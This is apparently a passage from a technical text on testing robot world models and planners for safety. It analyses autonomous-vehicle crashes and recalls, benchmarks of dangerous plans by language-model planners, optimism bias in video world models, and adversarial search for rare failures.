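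Latent models can lose information about a hazard when they compress an image. Wang and colleagues point out that two situations may be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something the robot needs to know to act safely. For instance, a full mug and an empty one may be equally easy to carry to the dishwasher. Training a model only to predict success at that task doesn't require it to represent whether the mug is full.

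Models also simplify how other people and vehicles move. In 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, to recall software that could wrongly predict the movement of articulated vehicles, which bend where their sections join. Simplified assumptions about pedestrians contributed to a death in Tempe, Arizona.

### Uber in Tempe: no prediction that a pedestrian would cross

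On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had predicted.

The software classified each object, gave it a likely goal, and predicted its path from that goal and its earlier positions. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would usually get the goal of continuing along the lane. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk got no goal. The software could still predict that they would cross, but only by extrapolating their observed movement, and only while it continuously classified them as pedestrians. It never classified this woman as a pedestrian, and whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions.

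| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

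The main failure was in representation, because the model did not include crossing the road away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian. State estimation made this worse by discarding the positions that showed the woman moving across the lanes.

The planner also responded poorly once it had the correct prediction. Uber had programmed the software to hold back emergency braking for one second in case the alarm was false. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision by braking within its limits, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften an impact. It sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before the collision. Uber relied on the human operator to step in, but she had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

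Uber had enough information to list pedestrians crossing mid-block as a hazard. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators reported occasionally meeting such pedestrians, and its training prepared operators for them.

After the crash, Uber added crossing mid-block as a possible goal and kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. It removed the one-second delay and allowed emergency braking even when it could only soften a collision. It also left on the car manufacturer's automatic braking, which it had disabled during earlier tests. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software predicted the crossing and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, early enough to prevent the collision. But Uber chose the changes with this crash in mind, so the simulation provides little evidence of how the software would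 perform in other situations.

### Waymo in Phoenix: a pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software and maps of 672 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed conditions that together could lead to such a collision. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface. The perception system gave the pole a low damage score. The pole was also in the car's intended path, with nothing else nearby that the car would have steered around.

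Waymo doesn't explain in the filing how the planner uses the damage score. If the score works as a penalty, as its name suggests, this is an underrated harm, because the car detected the object but expected too little damage from hitting it. An auditor who looked only at the planner's penalties might have missed the problem, because the score came from the perception system.

A road edge in the map, or a parked car beside the pole, could have kept the robotaxi away even though the pole's score was wrong. Test drives past other poles could therefore have gone well without showing that the software scored poles correctly. To find this kind of error, an auditor has to check the score itself or remove the other reasons for avoiding the object one at a time.

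According to The Robot Report, Waymo corrected the low damage score in a software update and added the missing road edge in a map update.

### Cruise in San Francisco: a misread collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

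Cruise commissioned an outside investigation. The published report consists of a legal review and a redacted technical analysis (Koopman, 2024), which the engineering firm Exponent carried out. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked the woman before the impact.

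The errors came afterwards. Carrier Management (2024) reports that most of her body was outside the laser sensor's view and that the software mistook the frontal impact for a side collision. One camera still had her feet and lower legs in view. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. The software also failed to recognise that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb.

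Cruise's system failed because its state estimate was wrong. The software had classified the event as a side collision in a traffic lane, after which pulling over can be sensible. Even a perfect model of the car's motion would not have predicted harm to the woman, because the estimate no longer included her. Auditors could have asked what the software assumes when a tracked pedestrian disappears from view at the moment of a collision.

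Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, Cruise traced the problem to its collision detection subsystem, which could make a car pull over when it should have stayed in place. Cruise had already paused its driverless fleet, and it first installed the updated software on test cars with human supervisors, as Autonomous Vehicle International reported.

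Cruise also estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. Auditors will often have to enter such wide ranges in the probability column. Even at the higher rate, a million miles of test driving would have only about a 10% chance of including one such collision.

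### Two Waymo recalls in 2026

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described a problem similar to the low damage score. Its cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. On 18 May 2026, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane.

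The wording does not make clear how many of these cars had recognised the construction zone. A repair that only changes priorities cannot help a car that doesn't know it is in one. Waymo's update to 3,871 vehicles addressed both recognition and priorities. It also made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, which helps when the state estimate is uncertain.

In an earlier case, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The car's state estimate included the hazard, but Waymo does not state whether the planner gave the flood too low a penalty or some other rule overrode that penalty. As a temporary measure, Waymo kept its cars away from places and weather conditions with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. It was still working on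 the final remedy when it filed the report in May 2026.

### Language-model planners that overlook known hazards

Some robots use a large language model as their planner. The model takes a description of the situation and generates a list of steps, usually without comparing rollouts. Researchers can test whether it accounts for a hazard by including the relevant facts in the description and checking the plan.

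Zhang, Qu and colleagues tested 23 models on a benchmark called DESPITE. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is near the table. Leaving the knife on the table completes the task but is dangerous, whereas putting it in a drawer is safe. The task description mentioned the child and gave exact rules for what each action does, but the models had to work out which actions were dangerous.

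The main comparison used 1,044 tasks. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to give a valid plan on only 0.4% of them but gave dangerous plans on 28.3%. (The paper's results section gives 28.7%.) GPT-5 with the highest reasoning setting did best on safety, but 18.6% of its valid plans were dangerous.

To separate planning skill from awareness of danger, Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a plan avoided danger regardless of whether the robot could carry it out. They call this share safety intention, $SI$. If $F$ is the share of tasks with a valid plan and $S$ the share with a valid and safe one, the results closely follow

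$$S \approx F \times SI$$

For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, $0.996 \times 0.716$ gives 71.3% safe plans, which leaves 28.3% that are valid but dangerous.

Under this formula, the share of valid but dangerous plans is $F(1 - SI)$, which can grow as a model gets better at planning. The smallest Llama model gave valid plans on 0.5% of tasks and the largest on 52.5%, while safety intention rose only from 41.4% to 52.0%. The formula therefore puts the share at about 0.3% for the smallest model and 25% for the largest, mainly because the smallest model rarely produces valid plans.

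These percentages do not predict how often a household robot would injure someone. Zhang and colleagues chose the 1,044 tasks because a panel of seven models had found them difficult. Their definition of danger also includes oversalting a dish and interrupting a church service. They tested the models in November 2025, and newer ones may do better. On the other hand, the descriptions contained few irrelevant details. When the researchers expanded 50 of the tasks with actions unrelated to the danger, the share of safe and valid plans fell by an average of 18.6 percentage points.

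Farag and colleagues tested whether models recognise a danger when asked about it directly, which DESPITE doesn't test. They first showed nine language models single actions, each with a description of the surroundings, and asked whether the action was safe. They then asked the same models to plan whole tasks in scenes with an average of 12 hazards. A text-based simulator ran each plan and recorded any hazards.

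Qwen3-32B judged 92.6% of the single actions correctly, the best result of the nine models. But only about 51% of its plans were free of hazards, even after it had seen examples of safe plans, received safety guidelines and reviewed its own work. Part of this gap arises because a safe plan must avoid every hazard. The model recognised 91.8% of the unsafe single actions. If it faced 12 hazards and caught each one independently at that rate, it would catch all of them only 36% of the time.

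Gemini 3 Pro's results are harder to explain this way. It recognised 99.2% of the unsafe actions, which by the same calculation should give about 91% safe plans, but only 37% of its plans were free of hazards when it had no safety instructions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the questions about single actions included a safety reminder and this planning prompt did not. With examples, guidelines and a review of its own plan, the figure rose to 85%, and it completed 78.19% of tasks successfully and safely, the highest rate in the study. The model could evidently recognise many hazards that it didn't take into account in its plans until the prompt drew attention to them.

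For some models, reviewing a plan made it safer but less likely to work. When GPT-5-mini reviewed its plans, the share without hazards rose from 61% to 70%, but the share that completed the task fell from 80% to 61%. The share that were both safe and successful fell from 53% to 48%.

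## Testing whether a learned model predicts failure when an action should fail

A model that has learned mostly from successful demonstrations may predict success whatever commands it receives. Testing it on more demonstrations of the same kind won't reveal this, because nearly all of them succeed. The tester has to give the model commands that should fail and check whether it predicts failure. Few benchmarks do this. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of 160 benchmarks, found that they hardly ever measure whether a model can predict the results of different actions.

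### How to run a paired test

A paired test compares a model's predictions for two action sequences that start from the same scene. For example, the task might be to put an apple in a crate.

1. Record a sequence of commands with which the real robot puts the apple in the crate, and photograph the scene before it starts.
2. Alter the commands so that they should fail, for example by opening the gripper halfway to the crate.
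3. Put the apple back and run the altered commands on the robot. Keep the pair only if the apple misses the crate, and repeat the run a few times in case the failure was chance.
4. Give the model the photograph with the original commands, then the same photograph with the altered ones.
5. Compare both predictions with what the robot did.

A reliable model predicts that the apple will end up in the crate under the original commands and somewhere else under the altered ones. If it predicts that the apple will end up in the crate both times, the model is optimistic. If it predicts a miss both times, the model can't predict the task at all, and the pair can't be used to test for optimism.

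The third step is necessary because a badly altered command can succeed even when it looks certain to fail. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) replayed altered commands on a real Franka arm, and 24 replays with a tilted wrist still succeeded. A tester who had assumed that those replays failed would have marked a model's correct predictions of success as errors.

### Optimism bias and six ways to cause a failure

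Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MIRABENCH*, give optimism bias a precise definition. Let $v^{*-}$ be what really happens after the altered commands and $\hat v^-$ what the model predicts. Let $Y(v, g)$ be 1 if the outcome $v$ achieves the goal $g$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$OB = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y(\hat v^-, g) \;\middle|\; Y(v^{*-}, g) = 0\,\right]$$

Optimism bias is the share of failing sequences for which the model predicts success. If the robot fails on 40 altered sequences and the model predicts success for 30 of them, the model's optimism bias is 75%.

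Yang and colleagues altered the joint commands of a GR-1 humanoid in six ways. The last column of the table gives the share of predictions, across four models, in which human annotators thought the alteration had too little effect or none.

| Alteration | Change to the commands | Expected failure | Judged biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient grip | Halves the left hand's commands after 40% of the sequence | The object slips | 66% |
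| Premature release | Cuts the left hand's commands to 2% of their value from 40% to 80% of the sequence | The object falls on the way | 62% |
| Carry slip | Runs the left hand's commands early, by a quarter of the sequence | The hand opens before the arm arrives | 50% |
| Contact oscillation | Shakes both arms through three cycles during contact | No stable grasp | 73% |
| Wrist tilt | Turns the wrist joints by 0.8 radians, about 46° | A misaligned grasp | 35% |
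| Approach overshoot | Multiplies the left arm's commands by 1.3 during the approach | The hand misses the object | 73% |

Yang and colleagues assume that each alteration causes failure, without executing the altered actions to check. The wrist tilts that succeeded on the Franka arm are one reason to doubt this assumption. Also, four of the six alterations change only the left hand or arm, so they would have no effect if the robot did the task with its right.

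Some of the models take written instructions instead of joint commands, so the researchers also put each alteration into words. The instruction for an insufficient grip describes the robot trying to pick up an apple "using only 0.1 newton of grip force". Two of the written instructions do not clearly describe a failure. In the wrist-tilt example, the robot grasps the apple awkwardly and then places it in the crate. In the overshoot instruction, the hand goes past the object, corrects its position and grasps it. A model that shows success in these cases has followed its instructions. The annotators judged Happy Horse, a commercial video model, to be biased in every wrist-tilt and overshoot case, which may partly reflect this wording.

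### What the benchmark found

The benchmark, MiraBench, covers 12 model configurations, six that take joint commands and six that take written instructions. Annotators assessed 906 generated videos, 410 of them for optimism bias. They made 16,704 judgments according to the main text, but 11,495 according to an appendix. Yang and colleagues checked an automated judge, a vision-language model that answers questions about images, against these judgments and then used it to score all 12 configurations.

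The automated judge tests for optimism bias indirectly. It compares seven late frames from the model's two predictions and checks whether the object is in roughly the same place or state in both. If most of the frames match, it labels the prediction biased. This is a fair substitute for the definition only when the prediction for the original commands shows success, because otherwise two matching predictions may both show failure.

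The judge agreed with the human annotators in 87.8% of 294 clear-cut cases. It did much worse on Happy Horse, identifying only a third of the predictions people labelled biased, so its score for that model probably understates the bias.

Eleven of the 12 configurations had a bias of at least 43.6%, including models with convincing videos. Kling 3.0 Omni, another commercial model, completed every ordinary task and kept objects intact in 94% of its videos, but the judge rated 64.1% of its altered predictions as biased. In one video from a different model, Wan2.2, the instruction called for the robot to try to lift a milk carton and fail, but the robot lifted it cleanly. The objects looked right in all 16 frames that the judge checked, so someone looking only for visual faults would have passed the video.

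Larger models were no less biased when Yang and colleagues tested two sizes of DreamDojo, the model trained on human video, before and after further training on GR-1 demonstrations.

| DreamDojo version | Parameters | Ordinary tasks completed | Optimism bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GR-1 training | 2 billion | 14% | 51.3% |
| Before GR-1 training | 14 billion | 18% | 87.2% |
| After GR-1 training | 2 billion | 92% | 76.9% |
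| After GR-1 training | 14 billion | 92% | 87.2% |

The GR-1 training made both sizes far better at predicting ordinary tasks, but it did not make either less biased. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of failures in the training data. The first two rows are weak evidence, because those versions seldom predicted success even for the original commands. The last two rows are easier to interpret, and they show somewhat more bias in the larger model. For another model, Cosmos-GR1, the figures were 82.5% and 84.6%. The samples also seem small, since most of the published percentages are consistent with 39 predictions per model (34 out of 39 is 87.2%). A difference of two points could therefore come from a single video.

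Human raters judged that in 62.1% of Happy Horse's 29 annotated cases, the altered prediction looked the same as the original or had changed too little. In 37.9%, they judged that it still showed the task succeeding. The lower figure is closer to the definition of optimism bias, because a prediction can change very little without showing success.

### Why a poor video model can look unbiased

Optimism bias counts a false success only if someone can recognise it. If a model turns the apple into a blur that fades away, nobody will see an apple in the crate, so the model scores zero, as would a model that generated pure noise.

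This may explain the results for Wan2.1, a general video model with no robot training. According to an appendix, annotators found bias in only 3.4% of its cases and no false successes. Yang and colleagues warn against calling it reliable, because its videos were often too poor to show a recognisable success. However, the paper's figures for Wan2.1 conflict on both bias and video quality, so it is unclear whether the model predicts failures well or just produces poor videos. A tester can avoid this ambiguity by counting only the pairs in which the model correctly predicted success for the original commands.

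A model can also appear to predict failures well because nothing happens in them. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) compared predicted scenes with the scenes that followed when a robot carried out the actions, in *Is the Future Compatible?* On most tasks the predictions were more accurate for successful runs, but on some, such as turning on a tap, they were more accurate for failed ones. In many of those failures the robot had stalled, so a prediction in which nothing moved was nearly correct. A paired test should therefore include failures with a visible result, such as a dropped apple.

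### Comparing predictions with recorded failures

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded outcomes, so it does not need to assume that any commands would fail. Its benchmark contains 335 episodes in which human hands or one of two kinds of robot pick up fruit, hang towels, pour water and open drawers. Most are about two minutes long and contain several attempts, of which about 40% fail. In another 60, which are shorter, an autonomous policy controlled the robot. A model receives the first image and all the recorded commands and predicts the whole episode, which the researchers compare with the real video.

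A vision-language model scores the predicted outcomes. After each attempt, it writes short statements about the real scene, such as which basket an apple is in, and checks them against the predicted scene. Five of the seven models were tested on the AgiBot G2 robot. Over the first 30 seconds, the best of them, GE-Sim 2.0, scored 72.5 out of 100, and the others scored between 51 and 56. Over whole episodes, GE-Sim 2.0 fell to 60.3 and the others to between 33 and 42. The models made these errors even though about 20% of the training data for this robot consisted of failed or clumsy attempts.

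The outcome score falls both when the model predicts success for a failed attempt and when it predicts failure for a successful one, so it doesn't measure optimism bias. It can also be high when the model is wrong about the attempted action, because it counts objects the robot didn't touch. If the gripper tries to pick up one of four pieces of fruit and misses, a model that shows a successful grasp is wrong about that piece but right about the other three, so it scores 75.

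Duan and colleagues also measured how closely the predicted positions of the arm and the object matched the real ones. Over the first 30 seconds on the AgiBot G2, the model Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the object, while IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. Every model predicted the motion of the arm, or the human hand, better than that of the object. Objects are harder to predict because their motion depends on contact, grip and friction, whereas the arm's is largely determined by the commands. In one drawer episode, the predicted motion stayed close to the real motion, but the prediction showed a drawer open after the real robot had closed it.

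This gap matters for safety because a robot often does damage through the object it is handling. An engineer who checks that the predicted arm follows its commands learns very little about whether the mug will fall.

### Catching a model that always predicts failure

A test that measures only optimism bias can give a good score to a model that is far too pessimistic. In a hypothetical test, a robot places a mug correctly in ten runs, and the tester creates an altered version of each run that fails. A model that predicts failure for all 20 runs has no optimism bias, but it is useless to a planner because it gives every action the same score.

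The false alarm rate is the share of successful sequences for which a model predicts failure. It can be used to detect a model that always predicts failure, since that model's rate is 100%.

The success-failure value gap is the average score the model gives to successful sequences minus the average score it gives to failed ones. A planner uses these scores to choose actions, so if the gap is near zero, the scores give it little basis for avoiding failures.

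AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The table compares three models on the mug test, with a score of 1 for predicted success and 0 for predicted failure.

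| Model | Optimism bias | False alarm rate | Value gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts success | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always predicts failure | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong about two failures and one success | 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 0.85 |

Pairing each of the ten successes with each of the ten failures gives 100 pairs. The third model scores the success higher in 72 pairs and ties in 26. Counting each tie as half gives $(72 + 13)/100 = 0.85$.

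A video model's predictions need a separate scoring method. *World Models Dream of Success* scores them by their distance to an image from the end of a successful run, much as V-JEPA 2-AC's planner compares its predictions with a goal image. Other models, such as Cosmos-Policy, estimate a value directly. Ruan and colleagues found that Cosmos-Policy generally predicted higher values for successful runs than for failed ones, so its value gap was positive.

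They also report AUROCs of 0.77 for Cosmos-Policy and 0.88 for a model called LingBot-VA. The score here measured how closely the prediction matched what happened next, which a planner can't know before it acts. The figures also exclude tasks on which failed runs had the better average score, so they are higher than they would be across all tasks.

Even a perfect AUROC doesn't make a model safe to plan with, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In the staircase example, the planner avoids the short route only if the model predicts a chance of a fall above 0.4%. Suppose the model predicts a 0.1% chance for trips that end safely and 0.2% for trips that end in a fall. Its AUROC is 1, but the planner takes the short route every time. The value gap would reveal the problem, since it would be only 1 point when the penalty for a fall is 1,000.

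Ten altered sequences are enough to detect a large optimism bias, but not to show that a model has little or none. A model that predicts success for 26% of the actions that should fail still has about a 5% chance of getting all ten right.

### Failing a task and causing harm

All the tests so far measure whether the robot completed its task. A failed task can be harmless, as when a gripper misses an apple and closes on air. A robot can also complete its task and hurt someone, for example by setting down a knife within a child's reach. A model with no optimism bias on these tests could therefore still fail to predict any of the harm a robot's actions would cause.

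With a small change, the paired test can also cover harm. The tester alters safe commands so that they cause something on the hazard list, then measures how often the model predicts no harm. The tester can still confirm the outcome by executing the commands with stand-ins, such as water for hot tea. The model has to predict the hazard in a form that someone can check, so a prediction that shows a mug tipping over but no liquid has missed the spill.

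Many harms come from an ordinary action in an unusual scene, such as wiping a stove while the burner is hot. MiraBench keeps the scene fixed and changes the commands, so it would not test whether a model distinguishes a hot burner from a cold one. To test for hazards like this, the tester can give the same commands in different scenes.

These tests cover only the changes that someone thinks to make. MiraBench's six alterations all concern gripping and reaching at a table, and Yang and colleagues describe them as representative, not exhaustive. A planner's search isn't limited to such a list, so it may find an action that the model overrates and that no tester thought of.

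## Searching a model for severe outcomes that ordinary sampling misses

As the staircase example showed, a planner that draws only a few predictions of an action can miss a severe outcome even when its model includes it. If a robot is about to drop an open bag of coffee beans into a container and its model gives a 1% chance of a spill, the planner would need 299 predictions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one spill ($0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$). A fast simulator can produce that many, but Vista, a video model of driving, takes one to two minutes per prediction on a high-end graphics processor, so it would need about five to ten hours for a single action.

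Comparing several actions doesn't help much. If the planner has ten equally risky ways to drop the bag and sampling happens to produce a spill for one of them, the planner picks one of the other nine. To find out whether the model can predict a spill, someone has to search for one.

### Importance sampling and adaptive stress testing

Engineers were searching simulators for rare failures long before video models existed. In importance sampling, the tester draws the random parts of a simulation from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then corrects for the alteration. Let $p(z)$ be the original probability of a random input $z$ and $g(z)$ its altered probability. After $n$ runs, the estimated probability of failure is

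$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i \,\frac{p(z_i)}{g(z_i)}$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose the beans spill whenever the bag is nearly full, which happens in 1% of simulated runs. The tester can make half of the bags nearly full. About 50 of 100 runs then end in a spill, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the estimate comes out at 1%. The method works well only if the tester has some idea which inputs cause the failure.

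In adaptive stress testing, a search or learning algorithm controls the simulator's random disturbances, such as a pedestrian's movements or sensor noise, and is rewarded for causing a failure through disturbances that are as likely as possible. Koren and colleagues applied the method to autonomous vehicles in 2018. It finds a likely path to failure but doesn't estimate the failure's probability, and the tester assumes that the simulator is correct.

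### Steering a video model towards a named event

*STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar search for video diffusion models. A diffusion model starts with an array of random numbers, the starting noise, and gradually turns it into a video, here in 50 steps. With the procedure used in the paper, the starting noise is the only source of randomness, so the same scene, robot commands and noise always produce the same video. Searching for a spill therefore means searching for noise that produces one. The noise consists of 57,600 numbers in the robot-arm model and 921,600 in the driving model, Vista.

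The search works as follows.

1. The tester phrases the event as a yes-or-no question, such as whether coffee beans have spilled.
2. The world model generates a video from random starting noise.
3. A vision-language model watches the video and gives a probability for each answer. The score is $\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$, which is −2.2 when "yes" has a probability of 10% and +2.2 when it has 90%.
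4. The program works out which small change to the noise should raise the score, makes the change and generates a new video.
5. After 10 rounds for the robot arm, or 20 for driving, it returns the video with the highest score.

The fourth step uses a shortcut. Calculating the best change to the noise exactly means tracing its effect through all 50 steps, which takes too much memory for the driving model. Seo and colleagues instead calculate how the finished video should change to raise the score, and shift the noise in the same direction. They could try both calculations on the robot-arm model, where only the shortcut raised the score, possibly because rounding errors built up over the 50 steps of the exact calculation.

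If the search can change the noise in any way, it soon reaches noise unlike any used in training, and the video becomes unrealistic. Three penalties prevent this. The first keeps the length of the noise vector typical. Random noise with $D$ entries nearly always has a length close to $\sqrt{D}$. For the driving model, $\sqrt{D}$ is 960 and the length has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so a length of 970 would practically never occur in training. The second penalises correlations between entries, and the third penalises noise that is too smooth or too finely patterned.

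A planner could use this search to choose actions. Let $f(\epsilon, o, a)$ be the video that the model predicts from starting noise $\epsilon$, recent observations $o$ and actions $a$, and let $C$ be the score minus the penalties. The planner then chooses

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\,\max_{\epsilon}\; C\big(f(\epsilon, o, a)\big)$$

The inner search looks for the worst plausible future of each action, and the planner picks the action whose worst future is least severe. Unlike conditional value at risk, this rule does not account for how likely that future is. A spill that happens one time in ten counts the same as one that happens one time in 100,000, if the search finds both.

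The method is also too slow for a robot that replans several times a second, since twenty rounds on the driving model take about 30 minutes. For now, it is useful for testing actions and preparing training data.

### A simulated car with known risks

Seo and colleagues checked whether the failures found by the search were real by using a simulated car whose true dynamics they knew. The car drives at 1 metre per second and can only steer. Every 0.05 seconds, it has a 20% chance of steering the opposite way from its command. A trip fails if the car enters a circle with a radius of 25 cm.

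A small video model was trained on 4,000 random trips and tested on 5,000 combinations of a starting position and a series of steering commands. Each combination was simulated 10,000 times with the true dynamics to find out which could fail.

The search detected more of the possible failures than a single random prediction or the worst of ten did, and it rarely flagged a safe trip. Without the three penalties, it predicted failures on many trips that couldn't fail. Classifier guidance, an older method that pushes the video towards the event as the model removes noise, did the same. Seo and colleagues also scored how far the generated images were from the training images. Ordinary predictions scored 167 and steered ones 172, compared with 195 for classifier guidance and 697 for steering without the penalties.

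A few of the false alarms may have been correct. A trip with a one in 10,000 chance of failing has a 37% chance of getting through all 10,000 of its simulations without a failure and being counted as safe. The experiment also did not test the vision-language model, because the score came from a network trained on the car's true distance from the circle.

### Results on driving and robot manipulation

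For the driving tests, Seo and colleagues trained Vista further on recordings that included collisions. They then selected 300 clips in which a particular event happened within the next 2.5 seconds. The event was a collision in 200 clips and something like a pedestrian crossing or a car merging in the rest. Given the same number of generated videos, the search matched the event better than the best random prediction did. On five rare events, 20 rounds of searching also beat the best of 40 random predictions. These scores measure how well a video fits a description, so they don't give the share of dangers that the search detected.

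The robot-arm tests measured recall, the share of real failures for which the model predicted a failure. They covered six tasks, including placing a knife in a light bowl and moving an open bag of coffee beans. The researchers trained a model called Ctrl-World on 100 to 250 recordings per task, with both successes and failures, and then gave it the opening images and commands from 100 failed runs. People judged whether each predicted video showed a failure. Recall was 54% without steering and 94% with it.

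High recall means little without a low false alarm rate, and the search predicted failure for some runs that had succeeded. These predictions aren't necessarily wrong because, as Seo and colleagues point out, a risky movement can succeed by luck. For the same reason, these recordings aren't enough to measure the false alarm rate. That would require repeating each flagged movement many times on the robot.

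The researchers also used the search to improve a robot policy called $\pi_{0.5}$, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. They trained one version on 40 successful demonstrations per task, weighted equally. For the second version, they cut a demonstration's weight to a tenth if the search could steer its predicted video to a failure. In 20 trials per task, the second version did better on every task, and the paper reports that it succeeded 71% of the time overall, compared with 39% for the first.

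This is good evidence that some successful demonstrations are too risky to copy. It is weaker evidence for the value of the search, because the experiment did not include a third version that used ordinary random predictions to identify the risky demonstrations. That version might have achieved part of the gain with less computation.

### Why the search can't find an omitted outcome

Seo and colleagues also tried to steer the original Vista, without the extra collision training, towards a crash, but it didn't produce one. In one example, the other car disappeared just as the two vehicles should have hit each other. Even with steering, this model's videos matched the description of a collision less well than random predictions from the version trained on collisions.

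The search can reveal an outcome that the model underweights because some starting noise leads to it. If an outcome is missing from the model, no starting noise produces it, and more searching won't help. Older methods such as importance sampling have the same limit. If the simulator doesn't model loose beans, importance sampling can't produce a spill, even though it can make nearly full bags common in the simulator.

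When a search finds nothing, the tester can't tell whether the model can't produce the outcome or the search missed it. The method makes only small changes to the starting noise, so it may overlook a collision that different noise would have produced. It also looks only for the event named in the question put to the vision-language model, which may not recognise it. A tester can check the search on a recording that ended in a collision. If the search can't produce a collision from the same scene and commands, its failure to find one elsewhere is weak evidence of safety.

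Finding an outcome that the model omits requires evidence from outside the model, such as a list of hazards, accident records, a more detailed simulator or tests on the real robot.

### Searching for conditions in which the model is wrong

*Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents BasinLens, a method that looks for starting conditions in which the model's prediction differs most from what actually happens. Because it uses evidence from outside the model at every step, it can find outcomes the model omits as well as those it gives too little probability.

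Their main test used a latent dynamics model called LeWorldModel on PushT, a simulated task in which a pusher moves a T-shaped block to a goal. The researchers listed 12,016 valid starting conditions, each a combination of pusher, block and goal positions, and allowed each search to try 64. For each condition tried, they ran the model and the simulator with eight random seeds and averaged the four largest prediction errors.

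BasinLens first tries three random conditions. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the error at untried conditions and how uncertain each estimate is. It uses these estimates to propose promising conditions from anywhere on the list. It also proposes variations on the four worst conditions found so far, each changing one coordinate, for example by moving the block left. From all these proposals, it picks the next condition to try, favouring conditions that have high or uncertain error estimates, are close to known bad ones, or are unlike any tried before.

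Shi and colleagues ran each method 64 times.

| Search method | Runs that found an error of at least 1.60 | Average of the largest errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.9% | 1.512 |
| Gaussian process alone | 40.6% | 1.547 |
| BasinLens | 54.7% | 1.572 |

Both guided searches did far better than random search at reaching 1.60. BasinLens's lead over the Gaussian process on that measure could be due to chance (p = 0.061), but its lead in the last column is more reliable (p = 0.0027). On some other models and tasks, including four tests on Atari games, a simpler search worked best.

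The largest of many noisy error measurements tends to overstate the true error, just as the highest plan score tends to overstate that plan's value. Shi and colleagues therefore measured the errors again with new random seeds. In a smaller library of 576 conditions, the 24 BasinLens selections with complete results had an average error of 1.311, compared with 1.186 for the simulator's default start. The errors recurred, but random search's selections averaged 1.292, so BasinLens had lost most of its advantage over random search.

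In the other, more convincing check, the researchers took the eight worst conditions from a library of 3,510 and measured the model's error at neighboring conditions, each one grid step away in a single coordinate. The error averaged 1.252, compared with 0.546 around randomly chosen conditions. A repeat with different seeds gave 0.997 and 0.648. The model was therefore wrong across whole regions, and a small change in the starting position would not have avoided the error.

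Some of the errors are easy to see. In a simulation with two rooms, changing the starting point raised the error in the predicted position from 13 to 89 pixels, because the predicted movement stopped early while the real one continued. In 92 of the 900 layouts examined in another simulation, the agent went through the opening in the wall, but the model predicted that it would stay on the same side.

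A larger prediction error doesn't necessarily mean worse planning. On four of the worst conditions, a planner that ranked candidates with the model left the block 8% further from its goal on average, while one that used the simulator brought it 44.5% closer. But in a follow-up comparison, switching from the model to the simulator improved progress by 44 percentage points on the conditions with the largest errors and by 47 points on those with medium errors. For a safety test, it would make more sense to search for cases where the simulator shows harm and the model predicts none.

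BasinLens needs a real outcome for every condition it tries. On a physical robot, 64 conditions with eight runs each would take 512 runs, which is feasible for pushing blocks but not for collisions with people. If the tester uses a simulator instead, the search can't find anything that the simulator also leaves out.

### Waymo's generated rare scenes

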